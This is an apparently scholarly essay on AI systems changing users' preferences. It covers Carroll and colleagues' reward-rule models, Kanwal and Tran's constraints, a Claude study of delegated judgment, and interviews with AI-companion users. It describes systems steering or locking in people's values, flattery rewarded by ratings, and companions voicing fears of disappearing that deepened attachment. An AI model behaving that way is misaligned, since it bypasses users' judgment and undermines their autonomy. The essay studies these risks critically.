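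To find out how much AI affects reflection itself, researchers could ask people who have used an assistant for a year whether they endorse a particular change in their preferences. They could then randomly assign participants to reflect alone, with that assistant, with a different one or with a friend, and ask again right afterward and two weeks later. If 80% endorsed the change after talking to their usual assistant, but only 50% did after talking to a different one, the choice of assistant would have made a large difference. We still wouldn't know which group had reflected better, since the usual assistant might be biased or might have more information about its users. Agreement between the groups would be more reassuring, although the two assistants could share a bias if their developers had trained them in similar ways.

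The essayist can't run this experiment on herself, but she can write down her answer before she asks the assistant. She can then ask it for the best case against that answer and show both to a friend who doesn't use the assistant. If she changes her mind, she can at least see which argument persuaded her and who suggested it.

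## What an AI system does when each self is made its standard

An assistant trained to score as well as possible by the essayist's later values can raise its score by changing those values, whereas a friend who judges whether her tastes changed for the better can't alter what happened. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out what a system would do if its developer made it serve the earlier self, the later self or some mixture of selves.

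### A model in which the scorer can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which never changes, scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, the horizon *H*.

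Carroll and colleagues replace a single reward function with a family of them, *R_θ*, one for each cognitive state *θ* the person could be in. The cognitive state covers whatever affects how she would score a step, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. A transition rule, *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), gives the probability of each new state of the world and each new cognitive state after an action. The system's actions can therefore affect both what happens to the person and how she scores it.

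If one policy scores best according to every cognitive state she could reach, the developer doesn't have to choose between selves. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The developer then has to decide which cognitive state to use to score each step, and the system's behaviour depends on that decision.

People's tastes change without AI too, so the model compares the system's policy with a baseline in which the system does nothing. Influence is any difference between the two in the ways a person's cognitive state might develop or in how likely each way is. Suppose the essayist had a 20% chance of coming to prefer short pieces within eighteen months without an assistant, and a 70% chance with one. The assistant's policy is then an influence on her, although we can't tell whether she would have changed anyway. The definition doesn't require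 intent or imply harm, so it covers a good teacher's effect on her pupils and might cover a system that acts at random.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers whenever the system does nothing for a step. His original self scores each exposure at −100 and each step of inaction at 10. His converted self scores exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. Each self also has preferences about what happens while Bob is in the other state. For example, the original Bob wouldn't want exposure even if he had already become a believer.

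Over five steps, the totals are as follows:

| Who scores the steps | Exposure every time | Inaction every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 400 = 300 | 50 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 | 50 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 50 |

In every row, no mixture of exposure and inaction beats the better of the two totals. When each step is scored by the self of that moment, Bob objects only to the first exposure, because he is a believer by the second. The system therefore accepts one bad score to get four good ones. Scoring every step by the final Bob rewards conversion even more, since he approves of the first exposure too. The system avoids converting Bob only when the initial Bob scores every step.

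Someone could reply that if conversion were so bad, the original Bob should have given it a lower score. If he had given it −351, exposure would total 49 and inaction would score higher. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, the original Bob could lower his again, and this could go on forever. To settle the disagreement, we would need a common scale for both selves, which Pettigrew's weighted average also needed.

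Now suppose Bob is already a believer when the developer records his preferences. Five exposures score 500 by those preferences and letting him recover scores −500, so a system that serves his initial self keeps him a believer. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again, even though he would now object. Asking him for his preferences again might not help, because as long as he is a believer he will ask for more exposures.

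This is lock-in, and here the system has to keep working to maintain it, since Bob would recover if left alone. In a more ordinary case from the paper, a therapy chatbot has a user called Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developer trained the chatbot on Charlie's preferences at that time, it might encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

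### The would-be poet

A system that ignores changes in preference can still have reason to cause them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it and scores every further step at −10.

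A system that serves the initial Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there. His change of heart doesn't raise the system's score, but it happens to come with the life he initially ranked highest. The system would do the same however miserable the later Derek became, because his misery doesn't enter its score.

A defender of the earlier self could say that Derek accepted unhappiness in advance. But he accepted being an unhappy poet who still wanted to write, and he may have wanted to write poetry only if he went on wanting it, as with the wish to swim by moonlight.

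A system that serves only a person's final self can choose which self that will be. In Derek's case, its best plan is to push him into poetry until the last step and then stop. This is probably because he then goes back to being the ambitious man, who never had to live with the result and gives the years of poetry a high score.

Bob and Derek both change in one jump, but preferences drift gradually. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game with gradual change, in which a robot helps a human player make soup. The player can carry onions to the pots or deliver finished soups, and she enjoys a task more each time she does it. Let *θ* be the share of her enjoyment that comes from onions. Each onion she carries to a pot moves *θ* halfway to 1, so a player who starts at 0 goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

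Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes onions has more chances to enjoy herself. A robot that scores each step by the player's tastes at that moment can raise its score by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. A robot that serves her initial tastes has the opposite incentive. If she picks up an onion out of curiosity, it does best by blocking her way to the pot, even though the onion would help them finish a soup. Both robots influence her tastes without saying anything to persuade her, by changing what is easy to do or stopping her from trying something new.

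### Eight rules for choosing the scorer

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that a developer might adopt. In the table, Bob starts as his original self unless otherwise noted, and Derek starts as an ambitious man who isn't writing.

| Rule | Whose values score each step | What it permits with Bob | What it permits with Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self of that moment | Converting him | Leaving him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
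| Final reward | The self at the end | Converting him | Pushing him into poetry until the last step | Gives nobody before the end a say |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaving him alone, or keeping him converted if he starts that way | Pushing him into poetry | Causes lock-in, and can leave later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would probably have had without the system | Leaving him alone | Pushing him into poetry | Can't credit improvement beyond the natural course, and can still change him |
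| Constrained real-time reward | The self of that moment, with no influence on his preferences allowed | Leaving him alone | Leaving him alone | Rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | The self of that moment, looking one step ahead | Leaving him alone, or exposing him if he is already converted | Pushing him into poetry | Misses delayed harm, and limits what the system can do |
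| Privileged reward | One self that the developer picks | Whatever that self prefers | Whatever that self prefers | Someone has to pick the self, and serving it can still change him |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could reach, each with a veto | Leaving him alone | Leaving him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The natural shifts rule is meant to avoid lock-in by following people's values as they develop on their own. It fails Derek because without the system he would have remained an ambitious man who didn't write, and that man wants the push. The constrained rule protects both men by forbidding any influence on their preferences. But it would also forbid a tutor from giving a bored pupil a love of mathematics that she wouldn't have found by herself.

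Several of these rules resemble existing training methods. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers comes closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain flattery in chatbots, since an answer that wins over the rater scores well no matter how it does so. Learning a person's preferences first and then training a system to satisfy them over a long conversation resembles initial reward. Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward in which the developer picks an idealized self as the standard. All these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, so we can use them to see which way a method might push a system, but not to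 predict how a particular product behaves.

The model uses many reward functions. A single one could instead treat Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, but according to the paper, this either amounts to real-time reward or leaves open which cognitive state should be used to score the step. Once a developer has chosen a rule, engineers can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward by including the whole history in the state. This works equally well for every rule, so it doesn't help the developer choose one.

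### Giving every self a veto

The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, is the paper's own attempt to avoid taking sides. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, which means that for every cognitive state *θ* the person could reach, the policy's expected total under *R_θ* is at least as high as that of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

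We can apply this to the essayist, using the invented scores from the discussion of weighting selves. Her earlier self gives the old life 8 and the new one 3, while her later self gives them 4 and 7. Suppose she would have kept the old life without an assistant. An assistant that moves her to the new life fails, because the earlier self's score drops from 8 to 3. An assistant that only helps her find sources faster passes if it raises the old life to, say, 9 for the earlier self and 5 for the later one.

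Bob's original self scores a single exposure 110 points below inaction, so every policy that includes one fails. This is a welcome result, but the rule also gives a veto to selves that would exist only if the system created them. Suppose Bob's bank has written to warn him about a fraud, and the assistant could point out the letter. A converted Bob would think the letter was part of the plot and score the reminder below silence. The rule then forbids the reminder, even if the assistant has never shown Bob a conspiracy theory and never will. The number of selves that can veto a system's help grows with the number of ways it could change someone.

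Inaction always passes, because the test is whether an action is at least as good as inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would therefore often recommend doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this is its main weakness. They suggest that if no helpful action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that recommends conspiracy theories, but less so for a tutor or a therapist, since people go to both partly to change.

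Inaction can also be hard to define. A chatbot that never replies isn't a useful comparison, and a news feed has to put something at the top. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If a developer instead used the feed's present settings as the baseline, the measurement would miss any influence those settings already have.

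### Planning further ahead

Under real-time reward, converting Bob earns more than inaction only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, exposure earns a total of 0, compared with 20 for inaction. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. One might hope to prevent harmful influence by making systems plan over shorter periods.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for situations with a finite number of states, no chance events and two possible reward functions. The person starts with one reward function, a particular action in a state the system can reach switches her to the other, and she can never switch back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it, then every best policy under real-time reward will include the switch when the horizon is long enough.

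The proof works because the system loses only a limited amount while changing someone, but keeps gaining for as long as it runs afterwards. In the first example of steering the essayist, the assistant scored 6 if it left her wants alone and 9 once it had changed them, though her old values gave the new life only 2. Suppose the steering takes three months, during which she still judges by her old values. Compared with leaving her alone, the assistant loses 4 points a month during the steering, or 12 in total, and then gains 3 points a month. It breaks even after seven months, so a system that plans eight months ahead will steer her.

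If the gain were only a tenth of a point a month, recovering the 12 points would take ten years. A system that planned far enough ahead would still do it. The theorem doesn't show that the influence would be bad, because a patient teacher also accepts early losses for later gains. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who can recover, but the same reasoning works in his case.

Shorter planning horizons have their own problems. In the clickbait example, misleading headlines attract clicks at first but later make users distrust the feed. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses these headlines, while one that plans further ahead can avoid them because they lose more clicks than they gain over time. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also make users addicted because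 doing so increases its reward.

A system's incentive to influence a person can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence scores higher in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested this system over 5 steps and over 20 would find nothing wrong.

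### Limiting how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and propose limits on how they may do it. In their model, the system estimates a person's well-being and tries to improve it, subject to five constraints. Kanwal and Tran separate the person's beliefs from her preferences, and divide her preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values.

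One constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much a person, judging by her preferences at a final time *T*, would rather have had some readily available alternative to what happened. This quantity is written *D*(*τ*; *θ_T*), where *τ* is everything that happens up to *T* and *θ_T* is her preferences at *T*.

Derek the unhappy poet would rather have had a different life, so the constraint forbids making him a poet and leaving him one. Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with all five exposures, so the constraint allows converting him. It therefore forbids influence that people come to regret but allows influence that makes them approve of it. We found the same weakness in the later self's judgment. Despite its name, the constraint doesn't require the final self to be informed or to know how her preferences changed. Kanwal and Tran leave the details of *D* open, so a developer could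 add those requirements, but the reflection would still start from *θ_T*.

They mention that a developer could instead require approval over a period of time. If the period included the start, the original Bob's objection would carry some weight. The developer would then have to decide how much, as Pettigrew did.

Kanwal and Tran also use another constraint, epistemic integrity, which handles Bob's case better. Under it, a system may not increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob breaks this rule however much he enjoys it. By design, the rule doesn't cover moral disagreement. It wouldn't apply to the woman who stopped giving to famine relief because she came to think of charity as vanity, unless the assistant had also told her something false about the charity.

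Requiring inner coherence limits how far a person's wants, goals, commitments and values can conflict. This would discourage a system from feeding a craving that the person's deeper commitments oppose, but a system can also remove the conflict by changing those commitments. Bob might fail the requirement if he craved conspiracy theories while still despising people who believe them, and meet it once he was completely converted.

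Bounded influence is the constraint that bears most directly on drift. It limits the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and her expected preferences under a baseline policy. One limit applies to the gap at each moment and another to the sum of the gaps over time. The limit at each moment restricts how far her expected preferences may be from the baseline, however slowly they got there. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a way to control the speed of change, but their formula doesn't restrict speed.

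The formula is more useful than the description for dealing with drift. Suppose the essayist's tastes would have stayed at 0 without the assistant, and the assistant moves them towards 1 by 0.05 a month. A speed limit of 0.1 a month would never stop this drift, but a limit of 0.5 on the gap between the essayist's actual tastes and 0 would stop it in the tenth month.

The formula compares averages, though, so it can miss some influence. If an assistant is equally likely to make someone much stricter or much more lenient about lying, her expected view is the same as it would have been without the assistant. The measured influence is then zero, even though the assistant is sure to change her view. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this change because it compares whole distributions.

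The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no help. For the essayist, we could compare the assistant with a good human editor, who would also have changed her writing. Kanwal and Tran also accept that staying close to a no-intervention baseline is the wrong aim for someone already sinking into addiction or violence. The constraint would then preserve the harmful course.

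The remaining constraint, empowerment, requires a system to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want, including their ability to revise their beliefs and values. This resembles the capability to change course we considered earlier. Kanwal and Tran don't say how large any of the limits should be or how to measure most of the quantities. They call these open questions that involve value judgments as well as facts.

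### What toy models cannot show

Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that seemed plausible for Bob's scores. The examples show that a rule can fail, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system serving someone's initial preferences has no incentive to change them. It would take data on real people to learn how often such failures happen, how large they are, and whether any existing assistant plans far enough ahead to steer someone over eight months.

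The model also assumes that the developer already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumption strengthens one of their conclusions. If it is unclear which self to serve even when the developer knows exactly what each one wants, better methods of learning people's preferences won't settle the question.

The model also leaves out distinctions that matter for judging drift. It combines beliefs and preferences in a single cognitive state, so it doesn't show whether Bob came to want different things or was only misinformed. Its reward functions score what happens in the world but not changes in cognitive state, so the original Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories but can't separately object to becoming someone who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score such changes directly, which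 would add meta-preferences to the model.

Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

These scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, although some would call the nudging paternalistic. No rule based only on the scores and transitions can do both. Any good reason to treat the two differently must depend on something the model omits, such as whether the system told Bob the truth, or whether Diana signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to push her to exercise.

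## Telling harm from growth by how the change came about

If we want to protect Bob but let the trainer nudge Diana, we could look at how each of them changes. We can then object to what happened to Bob and accept what happened to Diana without deciding which self should judge.

We often judge a change in someone's views by how it came about. If a woman comes to share her husband's politics after years of arguing with him, most of us would respect the change. If she came to share them because he sulked whenever she disagreed, we would worry about her, even if she ended up with the same opinions.

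### Legitimate change and the role of an assistant

The researcher Nora Ammann framed this in 2023 as the question of which changes in a person's values are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Ammann for the point that people can change their values voluntarily, perhaps by practising an art form to appreciate it better. They also cite Ammann for the point that a system serving someone's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences, so avoiding this requires a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

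The word "legitimate" is useful because it separates the process from the result. A government that won a fair election is legitimate even if it governs badly. Similarly, a legitimate change in values could leave someone worse off, and an illegitimate one could do her good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that consulting a better-informed version of the person avoids the problem. That works when her preferences change because she has learned something or thought harder. But when they change through drift or transformation, the new preferences needn't be any better informed than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also not satisfied with combining the preferences a person has at different times, as Pettigrew does, partly because this treats her as a collection of moments and ignores the practical unity of her life.

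Their role-based standard instead concerns how the AI system behaves. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, while one that helps a person with many parts of her life over a long time should meet the ideal of a good assistant. We already know some of what that ideal requires. For example, a good secretary reminds his employer about a meeting she would rather miss, and he doesn't talk her out of her hobbies to make her diary easier to manage. He can follow these norms without predicting what she will value in ten years.

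But an editor reviewing any single session between the essayist and her assistant might have found nothing to complain about. An AI's role can also change as the person does. Lee and colleagues interviewed people with AI companions, none of whom had set out to form a romance with one. Several had started with job applications or creative writing. A lover may criticise someone's religion, but we wouldn't expect this from software that helps with her CV. If one system has filled both roles, we have to decide which role's norms apply, and the role changed partly because the person did.

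### Four tests and their exceptions

The arguments about adaptation, autonomy and influence suggest four more specific tests of how a preference changed:

1. Disclosure: the new preference would survive the person learning what caused it.
2. Reasons: the change answered to something that bears on whether the thing is worth wanting, such as an argument, a fact or her own experience of it.
3. Revision: she can still notice the change, consider alternatives and act on them.
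4. Bypassing: whoever influenced her did not gain by getting round her judgment.

The disclosure test is close to Colburn's account of covert influence and to historical theories of autonomy. It can reject good habits that people form without noticing. Suppose a landlord secretly slows down the lift to save electricity, and a tenant starts taking the stairs and comes to enjoy them. When she finds out, she is so annoyed that she goes back to the lift. Her taste for the stairs fails the test, although it was doing her good. A harmful preference can also pass, since a gambler may read a detailed account of how slot machines hold his attention and still want to play just as much.

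The reasons test explains why we trust the wife who argued over dinner more than the wife whose husband sulked. But people can also reach bad values by argument. A clever student might start from a few plausible principles about merit and conclude, after considering an argument at every step, that nobody owes anything to people who can't look after themselves. His roommate can't find the mistake. To insist that his reasons must be bad, we would have to know which values are right, and the point of judging the process was to avoid having to know this. Good changes can also fail the test. A man may become more patient with his children after treatment for an overactive thyroid, without having learned anything about patience.

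A weaker version of the test is to check only whether the person encountered the considerations on both sides, as we did with the woman who stopped giving to famine relief. The student would still pass if he had read his opponents carefully.

The revision test is whether the person can still change course. It mainly measures how long any harm is likely to last. A teenager's habit of mocking his little brother does harm even though he could stop tomorrow. And some good changes are hard to undo. The man who used to hit his children may now be unable to bring himself to do it, and nobody would want him to regain that ability.

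The bypassing test has two parts because gaining from a change in someone is often innocent. Diana's trainer earns money when she exercises, but she hired it to help her do so. An influencer that gains by bypassing a person's judgment may still do good, as when a toothpaste company's catchy tune makes a boy want to brush his teeth. The test also misses harm caused by people who gain nothing. For example, a sincere friend may pass on a fear of doctors that keeps someone from seeing one for years.

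With AI systems, it isn't obvious who the influencer is. The assistant earns no money, but its developer may gain subscriptions or better ratings. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because training on people's ratings can reward answers that bypass their judgment. We should therefore ask whether anything rewarded bypassing the person's judgment, as well as whether anyone intended it.

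Since each test has exceptions in both directions, none of them defines harm. They are also evidence of different things. Failing the disclosure or bypassing test suggests that someone wronged the person, though she may still be better off. The tenant, for example, can complain to her landlord and keep climbing the stairs. The reasons test comes closest to showing whether her new preference is an improvement. We shouldn't count four failures as four independent pieces of evidence, because a company that profits from getting round people's judgment also has a motive to hide what it does and to withhold the reasons against it.

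### Delegated judgment in real conversations

To apply these tests to real users, we need evidence of how assistants influence their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small version of Claude filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger version rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, separately for distorted beliefs about reality, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. They then used software to group similar conversations and summarise each group.

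Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values. They imagine someone who believes that a forest is ecologically significant. While discussing a building project with an AI assistant, she comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should override protecting the forest. She still has the facts right, but her judgment no longer reflects what matters to her.

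A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they looked for users who handed moral questions over to the AI. In one moderate example, a user asks over eight messages whether she was wrong or selfish in a conflict about her sister's wedding, and whether she ought to feel guilty. A severe rating requires a more systematic pattern, such as a user asking for verdicts on several major parts of life and telling the AI that they trust its judgment more than their own.

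The scale excludes much ordinary influence, such as helping someone clarify values she already holds, offering several perspectives, or agreeing with a judgment she has already made. Matters of fact belong to the scale for beliefs about reality, where correcting a user's mistake counts as good behaviour. These exclusions fit the reasons test fairly well, since someone who changes her mind because of a fact or her own reflection hasn't had her values distorted.

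The definition and the ratings fit preference drift less well. After eighteen months with an assistant, the essayist's judgments may be authentic to her present values but not to her old ones, so we can't use the definition to decide whether they are distorted until we choose which self's values to judge by. The ratings would probably miss the change anyway. She never asks the assistant whether she is a good person, the rating instructions treat feedback on creative work as low-stakes, and the study looked at conversations one at a time. Each of her sessions might be rated "none" or "mild", even though together they changed what she wanted.

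Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgment, and 0.076% had severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users who delegated value judgments nearly always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely disagreed with it. Most often they wanted a judgment on someone in their lives, and the AI might call a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Unlike the cinema's hidden adverts for ice cream, the assistant hardly had to bypass these users' judgment, because they offered to set it aside. Sharma and colleagues accept that this isn't always a mistake, since people also defer to doctors and parents. It is riskier when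 the AI has heard only one side of a quarrel.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This matters for the bypassing test because a developer that trained its system on such ratings could be rewarding it for taking over people's judgment.

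A more direct test found a weaker incentive. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a preference model, which scores answers during training. Selecting more strongly by its scores didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so this model neither encouraged the assistant to take over people's judgment nor discouraged it from doing so.

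Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of them kept believing them. The researchers detected no distortion of value judgments in the main sample.

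The last result is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen. The method could detect it only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, and people who have come to share the AI's values have little reason to complain about them. Regret is a better sign of distorted actions than of distorted values, because someone who sends an out-of-character message can still judge it by her old values.

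Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with actual distortion of their actions. But regret was one of the signs used to classify these conversations, so the low ratings are unsurprising. The paper reports similarly low ratings for actual distortion of value judgments in the feedback data. This result deserves little weight because the researchers could not find a confirmed example to test the value-judgment classifier on.

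The main classifier also has limits. The researchers compared it with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment. It matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a generous standard when there are only four, because a classifier that labeled everything "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

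False alarms are a further problem when a category is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is truly severe, and the classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its severe flags will be mistakes. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases in their 50 conversations, so we can't use the agreement rates to estimate how often false alarms occur in ordinary use. Some certainly occur, since the scale for treating the AI as an authority picked up users who had done the reverse and made the AI call them "Master". The rates are therefore rough. The gap between relationships and software is probably real, given its size, but false alarms may also be more common in conversations about people's feelings.

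### Considered change and noise

People sometimes give a different answer because they never had a settled view, not because they changed their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers change by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank before their diagnosis and the number of violent crimes they had committed.

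Participants could complete up to five sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed attention checks.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when they had to weigh several considerations. People who weighed more factors or took longer to answer were also less consistent, so inconsistency isn't simply a sign of carelessness.

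Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection or more experience with the problem, and to ignore changes that come from tiredness or wandering attention. To help tell these apart, they measured how often a person gave her usual answer to a repeated comparison. They also built a simple statistical model of how she weighed the patients' features in each session, and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. The predictions matched less as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided.

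An invented example shows why the first measure isn't enough. Anna and Ben each see the same comparison twice in an early session and twice in a late one. Anna chooses patient A both times in the early session and patient B both times in the late one. Ben chooses A and then B in each session. Both choose each patient half the time, so they get the same consistency score. But Anna seems to have changed her mind, while Ben seems never to have had a settled view.

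Even Anna's pattern doesn't show that she changed for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants used fewer factors over time. A person might do this because she has decided, after thinking about it, that past crimes shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, or because she is on her two-hundredth comparison and wants to finish. Her choices could be identical in both cases. The researchers accept that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people change their moral preferences, and they asked those who completed all five sessions to describe their strategy.

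The study gives a sense of how large a change has to be to mean anything, though it didn't involve conversations with AI. If 15% of people's answers to hard questions differ after two weeks of living as usual, a study that finds 15% of answers changed after a month with a chatbot may have measured only noise. Besides using a comparison group, researchers should check the direction of the changes, because noise tends to move people both ways, while an assistant that nearly always suggests cuts should move most writers towards shorter pieces.

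### The essayist and two women with AI companions

The interviews by Lee and colleagues include two changes that people attributed to an AI companion. One woman, from South America, said the influence of her companion of eight months had led her to leave her religion. Her husband had once asked her to end the relationship with the AI. She told him that she loved it differently from how she loved him. The other, from North America, had been with her companion for nine months, and her relationship with her spouse had improved. She described being "called out" by the companion as a milestone, and the couple included the companion in some of their intimate moments.

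The study gives only a few sentences to each change, so many of the answers below are guesses or gaps.

| Standard | The essayist | The woman who left her religion | The woman whose marriage improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Objects to losing discovery and her friends | Probably objects, if she was devout | Welcomes the better marriage, but might be startled by the companion |
| Later self | Content | Probably approves, though we don't know how she feels about leaving | Approves |
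| Idealized self | Wants her friends back, undecided about length | Unknown | Probably approves, if her spouse agrees that things are better |
| Disclosure | Depends how she reacts to learning that the suggestions were one-sided | Partly passes, since she already credits the companion | Probably passes, since she knows the companion's part in it |
| Reasons | Passes for short pieces, fails for her friends | Unknown without knowing what the companion said | Seems to pass, through experience and criticism |
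| Revision | Depends on whether she can still write a long essay and find readers for it | Unknown | Unknown, since the improvement may depend on the companion |
| Bypassing | No sign of it, unless the developer gained from the cuts | Unknown, though her attachment gave the companion unusual influence | No clear sign, though the company gains from her attachment |

The verdicts come closest to agreement on the marriage. The woman presumably wanted to get on with her spouse before she used a chatbot, so her earlier and later selves can both welcome the improvement. She also said that talking to the companion gave her an emotional release that helped her treat others better, and she seems to have valued it for disagreeing with her. But her marriage could improve without any change in what she wants. Her attachment to the companion, which she hadn't set out to form, is the part of her story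 that looks most like preference drift. Her earlier self might welcome the better marriage and still be uneasy about that attachment.

We also have only her account. Her spouse may agree, or may be putting up with an arrangement that makes her happy. If the company withdrew the companion and the couple went back to quarrelling within a month, the improvement would have been less secure than it looked.

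The process tests separate the two parts of the essayist's change much as her idealized self did. Her taste for short pieces has some basis in experience, but nothing she learned counted against the evenings with her friends. Both approaches give her a reason to contact her friends, but neither settles how long her essays should be.

The selves disagree most about the woman who left her religion. If she was devout, her earlier self might think losing her faith was the worst thing that could happen to her, while her later self might see it as an escape. The process tests ought to help with this kind of disagreement. Suppose she asked the companion about the history of her scriptures, read some of the books it mentioned, talked to a priest and gradually stopped believing. Then she changed her mind in response to reasons, and her earlier self's horror wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.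 Now suppose the companion told her that her church would never accept their love and said it was afraid of losing her. She might have left at the same time and been just as content, but the companion would have used her attachment to bypass her judgment.

The second story is invented, but parts of it are plausible. She was one of several people in the study whose companions had voiced fears of disappearing, and Lee and colleagues report that hearing such fears often strengthened people's attachment. That doesn't show that her companion used her attachment to turn her against her religion.

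Her fundamental preferences may not even have changed. If she stopped believing that God exists, she may have stopped going to services for the same reason the commuter stopped catching the 8:10. Sharma and colleagues would then rate some of the companion's influence on their scale for beliefs about reality and the rest on their scale for value judgments. She may also have overestimated the companion's role. People sometimes doubt for years before they leave a religion, and they can give too much credit to whoever they were talking to at the end.

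An interviewer could learn much of this by asking when her doubts began, who first raised the subject, and whether the companion ever gave her the case for staying, then checking her memory against her saved conversations. The interviewer could also ask whether she thinks she could go back to her religion and keep the companion. If she thinks going back would mean losing the companion, she may not feel free to reconsider, even if her reasons for leaving were good.
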